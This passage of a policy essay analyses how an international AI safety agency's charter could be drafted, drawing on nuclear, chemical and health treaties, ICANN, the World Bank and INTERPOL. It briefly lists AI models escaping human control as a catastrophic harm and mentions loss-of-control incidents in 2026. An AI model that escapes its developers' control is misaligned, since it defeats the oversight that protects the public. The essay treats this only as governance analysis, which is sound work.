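The case for having one agency both limit dangerous training and widen access to AI is strongest if the agency needs nearly every country to join. A ban on dangerous training achieves little if developers can move to a country that has not signed. For governments without frontier developers, access may be the only reason to sign. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered a similar exchange, and even the Call for Control mentions unequal access. The demand for access is not limited to poor countries. According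 to Oneindia, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion of the 2024 resolution to urge the United States to drop its planned sanctions on investment in Chinese AI. In talks on a safety treaty, China could make relief from American controls a condition of joining.

Another reason to combine the two programs is that B may not trust A to keep its promise. Once B had let inspectors into its data centers, A could stop supplying technology and leave B with its loss of 2. If one agency ran both programs, B could at least threaten to hold up the agency's work until A kept its promise.

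However, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, won almost universal membership with the help of a separately run fund. China and India stayed out at first, partly because of the cost of replacing the banned chemicals. In 1990 the members created the fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and both countries joined within two years. The fund has its own secretariat and a committee with equal numbers from rich and developing countries. Its purpose is to pay for compliance with the treaty's controls, which limits what it can spend money on.

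An AI fund modeled on it would offer less, because a country with no frontier developer has few compliance costs to recover and wants a share of the gains. In the example, covering B's costs would only bring B back to zero, though A's gain of 6 is easily large enough to pay B more. A fund could offer computing time or training up to an agreed sum, and the safety inspectors would have no role in choosing the recipients.

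A separate fund would also make it easier to keep the United States in the safety agency. American officials cited the WHO's larger role in distributing medical products when they rejected its amended rules, and they might leave an AI agency for the same reason. If the fund had its own treaty, the United States could stay in the agency without joining the fund. But developing countries would also know that the United States could opt out, and a fund without the richest AI country might have little to distribute.

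They could reasonably ask for more than a promise, given how little the WTO's clause on technology transfer delivered. Negotiators could have the safety treaty take effect only after donors had paid several years of contributions into the fund. This would protect B from a broken promise without giving it a reason to expel inspectors in a dispute over chips. Donors would eventually have to renew their contributions, and B could still leave the safety treaty if they refused. But the agency would have no chips or money to allocate.

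## Do peaceful-uses guarantees limit technology controls?

States that give up a technology's military uses usually want a written assurance that they can keep its civilian uses. A treaty clause that gives this assurance is called a peaceful-uses guarantee, and an AI charter could include one to protect ordinary software. The guarantees in the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties have done little to stop exporting countries or the Security Council from restricting civilian technology. They protect only uses that comply with the rest of the treaty, and in practice the countries with the most power over the technology decide which uses comply. A guarantee can also enlarge an agency by giving it the job of promoting the technology.

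### Three treaties

The best-known guarantee is Article IV of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to develop nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Those two articles forbid members to spread nuclear weapons or, unless they already had them, to acquire them. Article IV thus promises members that others will leave their civilian programs alone and will help with them through "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

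Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, as reproduced by the security research group NTI, repeats the promise of exchange almost word for word. It also requires members to carry out the convention in a way that avoids "hampering the economic or technological development" of other members.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention guarantees peaceful uses in two articles. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI*, each member has the right to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, retain, transfer and use toxic chemicals" for purposes the convention does not prohibit. Article XI, which deals with trade, forbids members to maintain restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful chemistry and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention.

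Article VI also requires governments to admit inspectors, who must "avoid undue intrusion" into permitted work, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Chemical companies may associate the article more with inspections than with the right to peaceful use. *Information About the Convention*, published by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, calls it the non-proliferation or industry verification article.

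### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of substances. It covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research and medicine, and Kiribati's law on the convention, published by PacLII, lists the same ones.

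Under this criterion, a water company can keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that put the same chlorine into shells would be breaking the treaty. If the convention had instead banned chemicals by name, it would have had to prohibit both uses of chlorine or allow both.

The criterion also covers poisons the drafters had never heard of. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents not on any of the convention's lists. Members added Novichoks to the lists the next year, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

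The lists instead determine what companies must declare and, mostly, where inspectors go. The ban therefore covers a new poison from the day someone invents it, without giving inspectors routine access to every factory. An AI charter could likewise forbid any use of AI to cause a catastrophe and list the few kinds of system that companies must open to inspection.

Inspectors can't observe intentions, so they rely on types and quantities as evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention uses a similar test, banning agents with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. But the convention has no inspectors, so governments have had to judge one another's justifications themselves.

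### Who decides what is peaceful?

The longest dispute over a guarantee concerns Iran's enrichment of uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons, and the same centrifuges can produce either. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention enrichment. Iran argues that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes it, while the United States has denied that the treaty gives any specific right to enrich.

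Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) went further in May, saying that any measure meant to hamper the right, even partly, "materially breaches the Treaty". It wanted the members' review conference to declare that proliferation concerns could not restrict the right in any way. *NPT Article IV*, a conference statement published by New Paradigms Forum, argues instead that the right is conditional, because members' nuclear activities must comply with Articles I and II.

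The second reading fits the text better, because on Iran's reading the words "in conformity with" would have almost no effect. But the treaty doesn't say who judges conformity. Iran had hidden enrichment work from inspectors for years, and in 2006 the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching and then imposed sanctions. Under the UN Charter, obligations to the Council prevail over other treaties, so Iran would have had to comply even if Article IV did protect enrichment.

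A 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent for 15 years in return for sanctions relief, and stated that it set no precedent for other countries. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60 percent. As Scher and colleagues recount, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil, none of which has nuclear weapons, have enriched uranium without facing sanctions. The guarantee has worked for countries that the main powers trust, but it has not been applied "without discrimination", as promised.

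Exporting countries have also limited the promise of help. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what nuclear technology to withhold and from whom. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition for supply, although India has never joined the nuclear treaty. Treaty members could reasonably doubt the value of their inalienable right if a country outside the treaty could get better terms.

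The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, coordinates similar controls on chemicals, biological agents and equipment. In 1992, to ease agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia told negotiators that the group would review its controls with the aim of lifting them for countries that fully complied. The convention took effect in 1997, but the group still exists. India, which had criticized such controls, joined the group in 2018.

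The exporters' legal defense is fairly strong. The same treaties forbid them from helping anyone make these weapons, so they can describe a refusal to sell as compliance. Article XI prohibits only restrictions incompatible with the convention, and exporters say theirs are compatible. Neither group is an international agency with a charter, and each government refuses exports under its own law. A clause that restrained only an AI agency would therefore leave similar groups free to withhold chips and models.

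### How nuclear inspections grew

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors from the IAEA. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons program, part of it at a site they had been visiting. Until then, they had mostly checked the material that Iraq declared.

In 1995 the IAEA responded with measures it thought existing agreements already allowed, such as taking dust samples in places inspectors could already enter. The other measures needed new legal authority, so in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state could accept or refuse. Scher and colleagues explain that the protocol lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material and interview the people who run a site.

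Dust sampling expanded inspectors' powers through a new interpretation of existing agreements. This was probably adaptation rather than objectionable drift, since the agreements were meant to detect secret bomb-making. The protocol expanded those powers further, but only in states that accepted it. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Brazil long refused. Iran signed in 2003 but has not ratified it, and has twice stopped applying it.

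Article IV prevented neither step. The states that refused the protocol relied on the ordinary rule that a treaty binds only those who accept it, which would have protected them without a peaceful-uses clause. Refusal can now limit a state's access to enrichment technology, because since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has expected buyers of that technology to have the protocol in force or to accept an approved regional arrangement.

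### An agency that promotes what it inspects

The IAEA's Statute, adopted in 1956, requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. The Statute lists promotion first. The agency already had the task of promoting atomic energy when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 12 years later, but Article IV gave poorer members a treaty right to cite when they asked for more help.

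The help comes mainly through the technical cooperation program, which trains specialists and supplies equipment. Its projects include radiotherapy for cancer patients and the release of sterilized insects to control pests. Voluntary contributions pay for most of the program, while inspections are funded through the regular budget. Developing countries have long insisted that funding for assistance keep pace with funding for inspections, so a decision to expand inspections can also expand assistance.

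The two missions sometimes conflict. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, reported that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had received more than $55 million in technical cooperation from the IAEA between 1997 and 2007. The United States listed all four as sponsors of terrorism. After the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA's board cut back nearly half of the agency's projects there.

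Still, the assistance gives countries with no reactors a reason to support an inspectorate, and a cancer clinic adds little to anyone's ability to build a bomb. The founders also wrote the promotion of peaceful uses into the Statute, so this work was not mission drift. An AI agency with the same two missions would have a harder job, because the model it supplied to a clinic might also be one it was supposed to control.

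### Peaceful uses in draft AI treaties

Draft AI treaties borrow heavily from the nuclear treaty but leave out its right to peaceful use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has a clause that begins much as Article IV does, "Nothing in this Treaty affects the right of any State", but the right it protects is to regulate AI more strictly than the treaty requires, or to regulate systems below its thresholds. A government could cite this clause to ban a hospital's model, and the hospital would have no right under the clause to keep it.

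Two versions of MIRI's draft treaty go further. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues published the later one in November 2025.

| Draft | Freedom to develop or use AI | Exceptions for particular uses | Sharing and promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No express right | None | Members work toward distributing the benefits of safe AI globally |
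| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Small training runs need no approval | Two-thirds of a 15-member council must agree | Members may fund "beneficial uses of safe AI" |
| Scher and colleagues | Small training runs need no approval | The technical body may grant them, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Chip sales among members have a presumption of approval |

The versions of MIRI's draft differ most on research. Article VIII of the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts work that would make frontier methods more capable or efficient, with no exemption for medicine. The November draft calls research on specific applications "permitted and encouraged", as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. That is the closest any of these drafts comes to a peaceful-uses guarantee, but the technical body could narrow it by expanding the definition of restricted research.

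Another rule in the November draft could override the encouragement of peaceful uses. If the technical body can't be sure that a data center's chips aren't being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off. A hospital whose model ran on those chips would lose access to it, even if nobody suspected the hospital of wrongdoing.

Miotti's agency would also have two missions: enforcing the ban on large training runs and researching how to control very powerful AI. It could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that human-level AI could be built and deployed safely. Its researchers would then be supplying the evidence for ending the restrictions that its inspectors enforced. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, likewise pairs distributing AI's benefits with controlling its risks.

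### One model, both purposes

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, and a state that diverts some will have less than it declared. These measurements don't settle every dispute, as in Iran's case, but they give both sides evidence they can check. Chemical inspectors can ask why a small paint factory needs so much of a nerve-agent ingredient.

Quantity matters little for an AI model, because the same copy that reads a million scans for a hospital can also help someone design a pathogen, without reducing its capacity to read scans. The purpose also changes with each user and question, so the hospital's good intentions don't rule out misuse by a dishonest employee. Unlike a centrifuge, the model can also be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original with the hospital.

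Developers can't fully describe a model's abilities in advance either. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they use compute thresholds instead because they say nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. They add that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

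The nearest equivalent to "types and quantities" would be capabilities and access. A model trained only to find tumors has few capabilities beyond those it needs for that purpose. A general-purpose model has many that a hospital doesn't need, so the question is whether anyone at the hospital can access the dangerous ones.

### A guarantee that decides the hospital's case

Drafters could add a sentence to the specimen clause, modeled on nuclear treaties, that protects the right to use AI for peaceful purposes in conformity with the treaty. But the agency could then declare that a hospital's diagnostic model posed a catastrophic risk, so using it would not conform and the sentence would not protect the hospital.

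A more useful guarantee would say what the agency has to prove, and to whom. The following wording is also invented:

> "The Agency may not restrict the use of an existing AI system for medical care or any other lawful civilian purpose unless it proves to an independent panel that the system, as its user can operate it, gives substantial help in causing a catastrophe listed in the Annex. Any restriction shall preserve the civilian use if a safe means exists. This article applies to all the Agency's powers and gives it no task of promoting or supplying AI."

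If the hospital's model can only find tumors in scans, the agency loses, however much computation went into training the model.

Suppose the hospital uses a general-purpose model that can also design a pathogen. If the hospital reaches the model through the developer's servers, and testers with the same access can't get past the filters, the hospital can keep using it. If the hospital has the weights on its own computers, an employee or a thief could remove the filters, so the agency could probably prohibit that arrangement. It would still have to let the hospital use the model through the developer's servers, if that was safe. A criminal group would gain nothing by calling itself a clinic, because the test depends on what users can do with the system, not on how they describe themselves.

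The guarantee's drawback is that the agency would have to leave a model in use while it gathered proof. Drafters could let the agency suspend a model for a few days in an emergency, but a model whose danger nobody knew how to test for would stay in use.

The wording covers only existing systems because the agency can't test one that nobody has trained. A hospital that wanted to train its own large model would need a separate rule. Under the book version of MIRI's draft, a request counts as approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days. That would help, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. If it could do so only once, the hospital would know the latest date it would have an answer.

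The guarantee would not bind exporting governments, so it could not have helped a foreign hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Negotiators could also require members to give reasons before cutting off civilian users in another member state, and to let the panel review those reasons. The United States would probably resist, as Australia Group members resisted giving up their controls.

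## Which charter wording has kept mandates in place?

Charters have limited mandates most effectively by forbidding particular acts, whatever the reason for them. Excluding a whole subject, such as politics, has worked less well because officials could often show that new work also belonged to a subject they were allowed to handle. Time limits have ended powers when renewal needed the consent of states that might refuse, but they have done little when the official who used a power could also extend it.

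The evidence for this is a handful of case studies. Heldt and colleagues rated how precise UN mandates were but did not compare kinds of clause. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos compared 234 treaties in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), mainly to explain why states choose features such as time limits rather than to test whether those features later kept an organization within its mandate.

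### ICANN and the content of websites

The US government gave up its oversight of ICANN in 2016. A group of noncommercial internet users, quoted by the trade news site Domain Incite, said that limits on ICANN's mission were a condition of this change. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* forbid ICANN to regulate online services that rely on the internet's names and addresses, or the content they carry. The bylaws explain in parentheses that to regulate means to "impose rules and restrictions on" something.

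The test came when ICANN prepared to accept applications for new domain endings, like .com or .music. The companies that run these endings, called registries, sometimes promise to restrict what appears on websites that use them, often to satisfy someone who objects to their application. Domain Incite's *ICANN* gives .sucks and .music as examples from the previous round, in 2012. A policy working group wanted to let registries write new promises of this kind into their contracts with ICANN, which would enforce them. Supporters argued that ICANN would not be regulating anybody, because the registries would be making the promises voluntarily.

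ICANN's board rejected the plan in June 2024, with fourteen votes for rejection and one abstention. The working group had suggested that an independent monitor could judge whether a registry had broken its promise. According to ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2024), the board replied that ICANN would still be the one to punish the registry. The board also relied on the bylaw's words in parentheses. Because "regulate" includes imposing a rule as well as enforcing it, ICANN would probably break the bylaw just by signing the contract.

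The bylaw's exceptions caused more trouble than its prohibition. The bylaw forbids ICANN from regulating content "outside the express scope" of its mission, and another passage lets ICANN enforce agreements, "including public interest commitments", that serve the mission. Supporters of the plan relied on both exceptions. The board read them narrowly, reasoning that restrictions on websites' content do little for the stability of the naming system, but a different board might have read them more broadly. The promises from 2012 survived because the bylaws protected existing contracts.

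The board enforced the limit against its own policy-makers, and it had good reason to, because the noncommercial users had threatened a legal challenge. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN*, reports that board member Becky Burr feared that if a review panel struck down one promise, all the others might be at risk. This was a fairly easy test, because most registries, the companies that ICANN would have regulated, also opposed the plan and wanted the limit to hold.

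The wording reduced flexibility only slightly. Applicants lost one way of answering objections, though they can still make the same promises outside their ICANN contracts. ICANN's staff must check whether each proposed promise restricts content or only something else, such as who may register a name.

### The World Bank and politics

The World Bank's founders also wrote a prohibition into its charter, but it has not held over time. Under Article IV, section 10 of the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the Bank may not "interfere in the political affairs of any member" or let a member's political character influence its decisions. The section also provides that "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions".

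At first the Bank applied section 10 strictly. The UN General Assembly had asked it not to lend to Portugal, because of its colonies, or to South Africa, because of apartheid. The Bank cited section 10 and lent to both in 1966.

The World Bank moved into politics through the conditions on its loans. Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel, described the steps in a memorandum of November 1990, kept in the World Bank archive file *PRDDR*. In 1980 the Bank began lending to countries in financial crisis if they agreed to reform their economic policies. Some governments could not carry out the reforms, so the Bank added conditions about restructuring ministries, cutting the number of civil servants and selling state companies. By 1989 a Bank study of sub-Saharan Africa was calling for independent judges, a free press and respect for human rights. The study defined governance as "the exercise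 of political power to manage a nation's affairs", which is hard to distinguish from politics.

Shihata warned that it would be a "grave contradiction" for the Bank to interfere in its members' governance beyond what its own rules allowed. But he accepted work on governance matters such as the civil service, reliable laws and control of public money, because they affect the economy. He ruled out taking sides in party politics. He thus justified some political involvement using the sentence about economic considerations, which the founders had written to keep politics out.

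Within five years, the boundary needed clarifying again. *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (2003) reports that in June 1995 several of the Bank's executive directors noted that its documents increasingly contained political statements and asked for another legal opinion. In 2023 the Bank stopped new lending to Uganda for about two years over a law against homosexuality, arguing that it had to protect people from being excluded from its projects.

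Nobody outside the Bank has enforced Section 10. The Bank's lawyers interpret the section, and its board, on which rich countries hold much of the voting power, accepts or rejects their advice. Many borrowers objected to the Bank's work on governance but needed the loans. Still, the section has had some effect. When governments wanted a bank that would support multiparty democracy in Eastern Europe, they created a new one in 1990, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and wrote its political aims into its charter.

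A strict reading of section 10 had a moral drawback in the case of apartheid and would also have stopped the Bank from dealing with corruption that wasted its loans. The looser reading is probably better for development. But a borrower that joined in the 1940s because the charter excluded politics got much less protection than it had reason to expect.

### INTERPOL's case-by-case screening

INTERPOL, which helps national police forces share information, has a similar rule that has held somewhat better. Article 3 of its constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". The rule matters most for red notices, in which one country asks the others to find a person and provisionally arrest them.

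A specialist team at INTERPOL's headquarters checks each request for a red notice before publication. Most cases mix political and criminal elements, so the team asks which predominates. It considers factors such as the nature of the offense, the person's status and the general context of the case. A murder charge against an opposition politician might pass if there is evidence of a killing, while a charge of insulting the president should fail. People who think they are the subject of a notice can complain to a separate commission, which can have it deleted.

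INTERPOL has used Article 3 against powerful members. It repeatedly refused to act on Russian requests for Bill Browder, a financier who had campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials. But its screening has missed cases. In November 2018 Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer whom Australia had recognized as a refugee, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. INTERPOL's policy should have prevented the notice. INTERPOL canceled it within days, but Thailand held him until February.

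For decades Article 3 also kept INTERPOL largely out of terrorism, which INTERPOL regarded as political. In 1984 its members adopted guidelines that allowed cooperation against violent crimes even when the motive was political. This was adaptation, because the members did it openly and most of them wanted it. But INTERPOL took on a large new subject without amending Article 3.

INTERPOL's rule probably held better than the World Bank's because INTERPOL's staff apply it to one named person at a time, using published criteria, and that person has a strong reason to object. Nobody is in the same position when a bank slowly broadens its loan conditions.

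### A denial of authority at the WHO

States can also specify in a treaty which powers it does not give an organization. Article 22 of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), denies the WHO's Secretariat and Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a member's laws or policies. It includes examples that voters can understand, such as travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns.

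Article 22's denial of powers has two gaps. It covers the WHO's officials but not the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states that join the Pandemic Agreement, which guides those officials and can "take the decisions necessary" to implement the agreement. It also covers only powers claimed under the Pandemic Agreement, so it would not stop members from later giving the Director-General binding powers under the International Health Regulations.

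Nobody can enforce Article 22 yet, because the agreement isn't in force. States can't sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and 60 must then ratify the agreement. They failed to agree on the annex in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. By November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). So far, Article 22 has been tested only politically, and it did not persuade the United States to stay in the WHO. It took away almost no flexibility, since it ruled out powers that the rest of the agreement did not give.

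### Closed lists, opt-outs and budgets

A closed list that only an amendment can change is rigid, as the old list of three diseases showed, but it can keep a mandate in place. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court limits the court to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Governments have proposed adding terrorism, drug trafficking and, more recently, severe destruction of the environment, but none has been added.

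Member states control this list, since adding a crime requires their ratification. The drawback is that the prosecutor could not charge Russian leaders with aggression after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because the members had exempted nationals of states outside the court from that charge. In 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a separate tribunal.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that in September the draft pandemic annex covered any pathogen that could spread in a sustained way among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. Negotiators were still discussing whether to add a "non-exhaustive list" of pathogens, which would give laboratories useful examples but would not limit the annex to the pathogens on it.

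An opt-out protects the state that uses it but does not stop the organization's mandate from expanding for other states, and it can make expansion easier. Ordinary amendments to the Pandemic Agreement bind only the states that accept them. For technical annexes, however, the agreement allows a procedure under which a new annex binds every member that does not object within six months, even one that overlooked the notice. If negotiators put an AI agency's compute threshold in a technical annex under this procedure, the agency could reach more developers each time a government failed to object in time.

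Limits on spending can be very effective, and sometimes they stop work they do not forbid. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, from using its injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress did not forbid research on gun injuries, but it took away the amount the agency had been spending on it. Officials took this as a warning and funded very little of the research for more than two decades.

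Earmarked funding usually widens the mandates of international organizations, because donors attach money to new work they want done, as they did with UNDP's climate projects. To limit an AI agency, a charter would have to list the work the agency could not pay for with money from any source, including voluntary contributions from a rich member.

### How a sunset clause reverses the default

A power normally lasts until somebody takes it away, but under a sunset clause it ends on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This matters most when members are divided. Suppose they have only a 30 percent chance of agreeing on anything at each review. A permanent power has at least a 70 percent chance of surviving the first review and a 34 percent chance of surviving three. A power that needs renewal has at most a 30 percent chance of surviving the first and a 3 percent chance of surviving three.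 With a sunset clause, the agency in the earlier example of three states with a veto could no longer rely on the state that liked a broad mandate to block every cut.

In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint investigation with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After the investigators blamed the Syrian government for an attack with the nerve agent sarin, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate, which ended in November 2017. The time limit held, but it ended an investigation that most of the Council wanted to continue.

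In June 2018 the task of assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria passed to the chemical weapons organization, whose members voted 82 to 24 to take it on, over Russia's objection that this exceeded the organization's mandate. Similarly, when the European Coal and Steel Community's founding treaty expired in 2002 after 50 years, the European Community, which had the same members, took over its remaining work. After a sunset clause ends one body's power, states can still give the same power to another body.

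Renewal can also become routine, or temporary powers can be made permanent. The WHO's emergency recommendations on polio are supposed to expire after three months, but the Director-General has kept extending them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers and set an end date for 16 of the provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A charter can guard against both outcomes by allowing only the member states to renew the mandate and limiting how long each renewal lasts.

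Drafters also need to check whether a time limit ends a power or a restriction. For its first ten years, the World Bank had to charge a commission of between 1 and 1.5 percent a year on loans it made with borrowed money. That restriction then expired, and the Bank could choose its own rate.

### The specimen clause redrafted

The original specimen clause reads:

> "The Agency shall prevent the development and use of AI systems that pose catastrophic risks, and may take the measures necessary to that end."

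A tighter version could combine a closed list, prohibitions on particular acts, and an expiry date:

> "(1) The Agency may order a member state to stop, or set conditions on, the training or release of a frontier AI model that would cause, or substantially help cause, a harm listed in the Annex. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best one available 12 months earlier. (2) The Annex lists only the following harms, where they are likely to kill more than 1,000 people: an attack with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; a cyberattack on essential services; and the actions of a model that has escaped human control. An addition to the Annex applies only to member states that have ratified it. (3) The Agency shall not restrict what people say or write, or what AI models express other than instructions for causing a listed harm. It shall not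 allocate computing power, AI models or money among states, or regulate software other than frontier AI models. It shall not do any of these things by order, contract, recommendation or payment, or through another body, even to prevent a listed harm. (4) The power in clause 1, and every order made under it, ends after five years unless the member states renew it, for no more than five years at a time."

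| Change | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| "Use" becomes "release" | Orders telling a hospital or a small firm how it may use a model it already has |
| "AI systems" becomes "frontier AI model", with a standard that rises as models improve | Control of ever smaller developers as old capabilities get cheaper |
| "Catastrophic risks" becomes a closed list with a minimum number of deaths | Orders about election persuasion, biased hiring or market crashes |
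| "Measures necessary" becomes a power to stop or set conditions on training and release | A register of chips that turns into a system for rationing them |
| Named acts are forbidden by any means | "Voluntary" guidelines on political speech, bans on publishing research, and a program for distributing chips |
| The power expires | An expansion that survives because members can't agree to reverse it |

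The agency could probably still inspect data centers under the doctrine of implied powers, because it could not otherwise tell which models to stop. The most likely dispute would be over the exception for "instructions for causing a listed harm", as the exceptions caused the argument at ICANN. An official might claim that a history of chemical warfare contained such instructions. An order against releasing a model could also disrupt hospitals waiting for it, so the charter would still need a peaceful-uses guarantee. After five years, a government angry about something else could let the agency's main power lapse, as Russia did with the investigation in Syria.

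The tighter text would also miss a serious danger. Scientists train some AI models on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and these models can help design proteins or viruses. Suppose a university laboratory trained one that could make a virus spread more easily between people. An attack with that virus would be a listed harm, but the agency could not stop the model's release because the model would not be general-purpose.

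Negotiators could extend the first paragraph to any model that helps with biological weapons, but much of academic biology would then come under the agency. They could instead add a narrow category for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This would reach fewer laboratories, but someone would still have to decide which models were dangerous. If they did neither, the agency could tell governments what the model can do, but under the third paragraph it could not even recommend that they restrict it.

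## Should an AI agency be narrow or comprehensive?

A narrow AI safety agency is better if other organizations deal with the harms it leaves out. If none do, governments will ask the agency to handle those harms too, because it will have the experts and the money. A comprehensive agency would formally cover more harms, but the United States would almost certainly not join, and the countries that did would probably give it only weak powers.

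### A mandate that rivals could accept

Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech may still agree that nobody should lose control of a dangerous AI system. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer builds on this overlap by proposing an organization that would work only on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation because she thinks global agreement on them is unachievable. The European Union would bring the founders together without trying to write its own values into the charter.

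This is a good argument about membership, since China and the United States could both sign a text that doesn't mention what a chatbot may say about Taiwan. But Bayer's method of enforcement would reach well beyond catastrophes. Many customers use a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. Her organization would license API connections for high-risk models and could revoke the access keys of anyone who broke its principles. A hospital, a bank and a newspaper might all depend on such keys. States could veto the basic standards but not enforcement decisions, so a government could not veto a decision to cut off one of its newspapers, though the newspaper might be able to appeal.

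Bayer also suggests the organization could later add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. These are close to the subjects she left out to get agreement, so a government that joined because the charter didn't mention privacy could reasonably feel misled.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil opposes a broad UN agency because it would have to handle problems with little in common. Autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition is a human rights problem, and poor countries' lack of AI is a development problem. UN members struggle to agree on even one of these. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, India, Russia and three other countries voted against it, and China, Israel, Turkey and five others abstained, even though it wasn't binding.

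Nabil doesn't support a narrow safety agency either. He doubts that an IAEA for AI would work, because governments mostly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful but don't agree on which long-term AI risks are real. He wants existing UN agencies to work on AI in their own fields, mainly through voluntary frameworks. That might be enough for facial recognition, but no UN agency is responsible for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. Since the incidents of 2026, governments also probably agree more about these dangers than they did when Nabil wrote.

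In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, cite infectious diseases as well as nuclear weapons as global risks that the world has governed before (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). These examples don't clearly favor a nuclear-style agency, because the WHO has a much broader subject than the IAEA and weaker powers of inspection. Both also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign to prohibit specific uses of AI. The campaign's concerns include systematic human rights abuses as well as loss of control, according to one of its press releases.

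### What a safety agency would leave out

Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, argued in IPS Journal in October 2026 that treating AI as a security problem leaves out too much. She complained that the Security Council's September briefing had ignored AI's effects on jobs, inequality and discrimination, which she said are already hurting people and can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. Many Council members had said that their work should not intrude on other UN agencies, and Ramos replied that spreading responsibility across everyone leaves no one in charge.

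Harms such as discrimination in hiring are less speculative than most catastrophes, but a country can deal with many of them by itself. If a hiring tool rejects women, a national court can order the employer to stop using it, while no court in Kenya can stop a dangerous training run in California. An international agency is therefore more necessary for the training run, even if the hiring tool has hurt more people so far.

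Some of the harms Ramos describes, such as the concentration of AI profits in a few companies, do need international action, but her own example shows how hard that is to get. In 2021 countries agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, and she says the effort unraveled when President Trump withdrew the United States on returning to office. If members of an AI agency had to agree on taxation as well as safety, the agency could lose the United States, its most important member, over taxes.

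Another argument for breadth comes from the suspicion that a narrow mandate suits the companies. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, accuse large technology companies of shifting attention from the harm their products already cause to more speculative harm. They say the companies succeeded in framing the 2023 British AI Safety Summit this way. The accusation is somewhat plausible, since a company may prefer inspections for pathogen risks to inspections of its labor practices. But an agency that stopped a training run would cost the company far more than one that published a report on bias. Loss of control is also no longer merely speculative after the attack on Hugging Face.

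### One institution or many?

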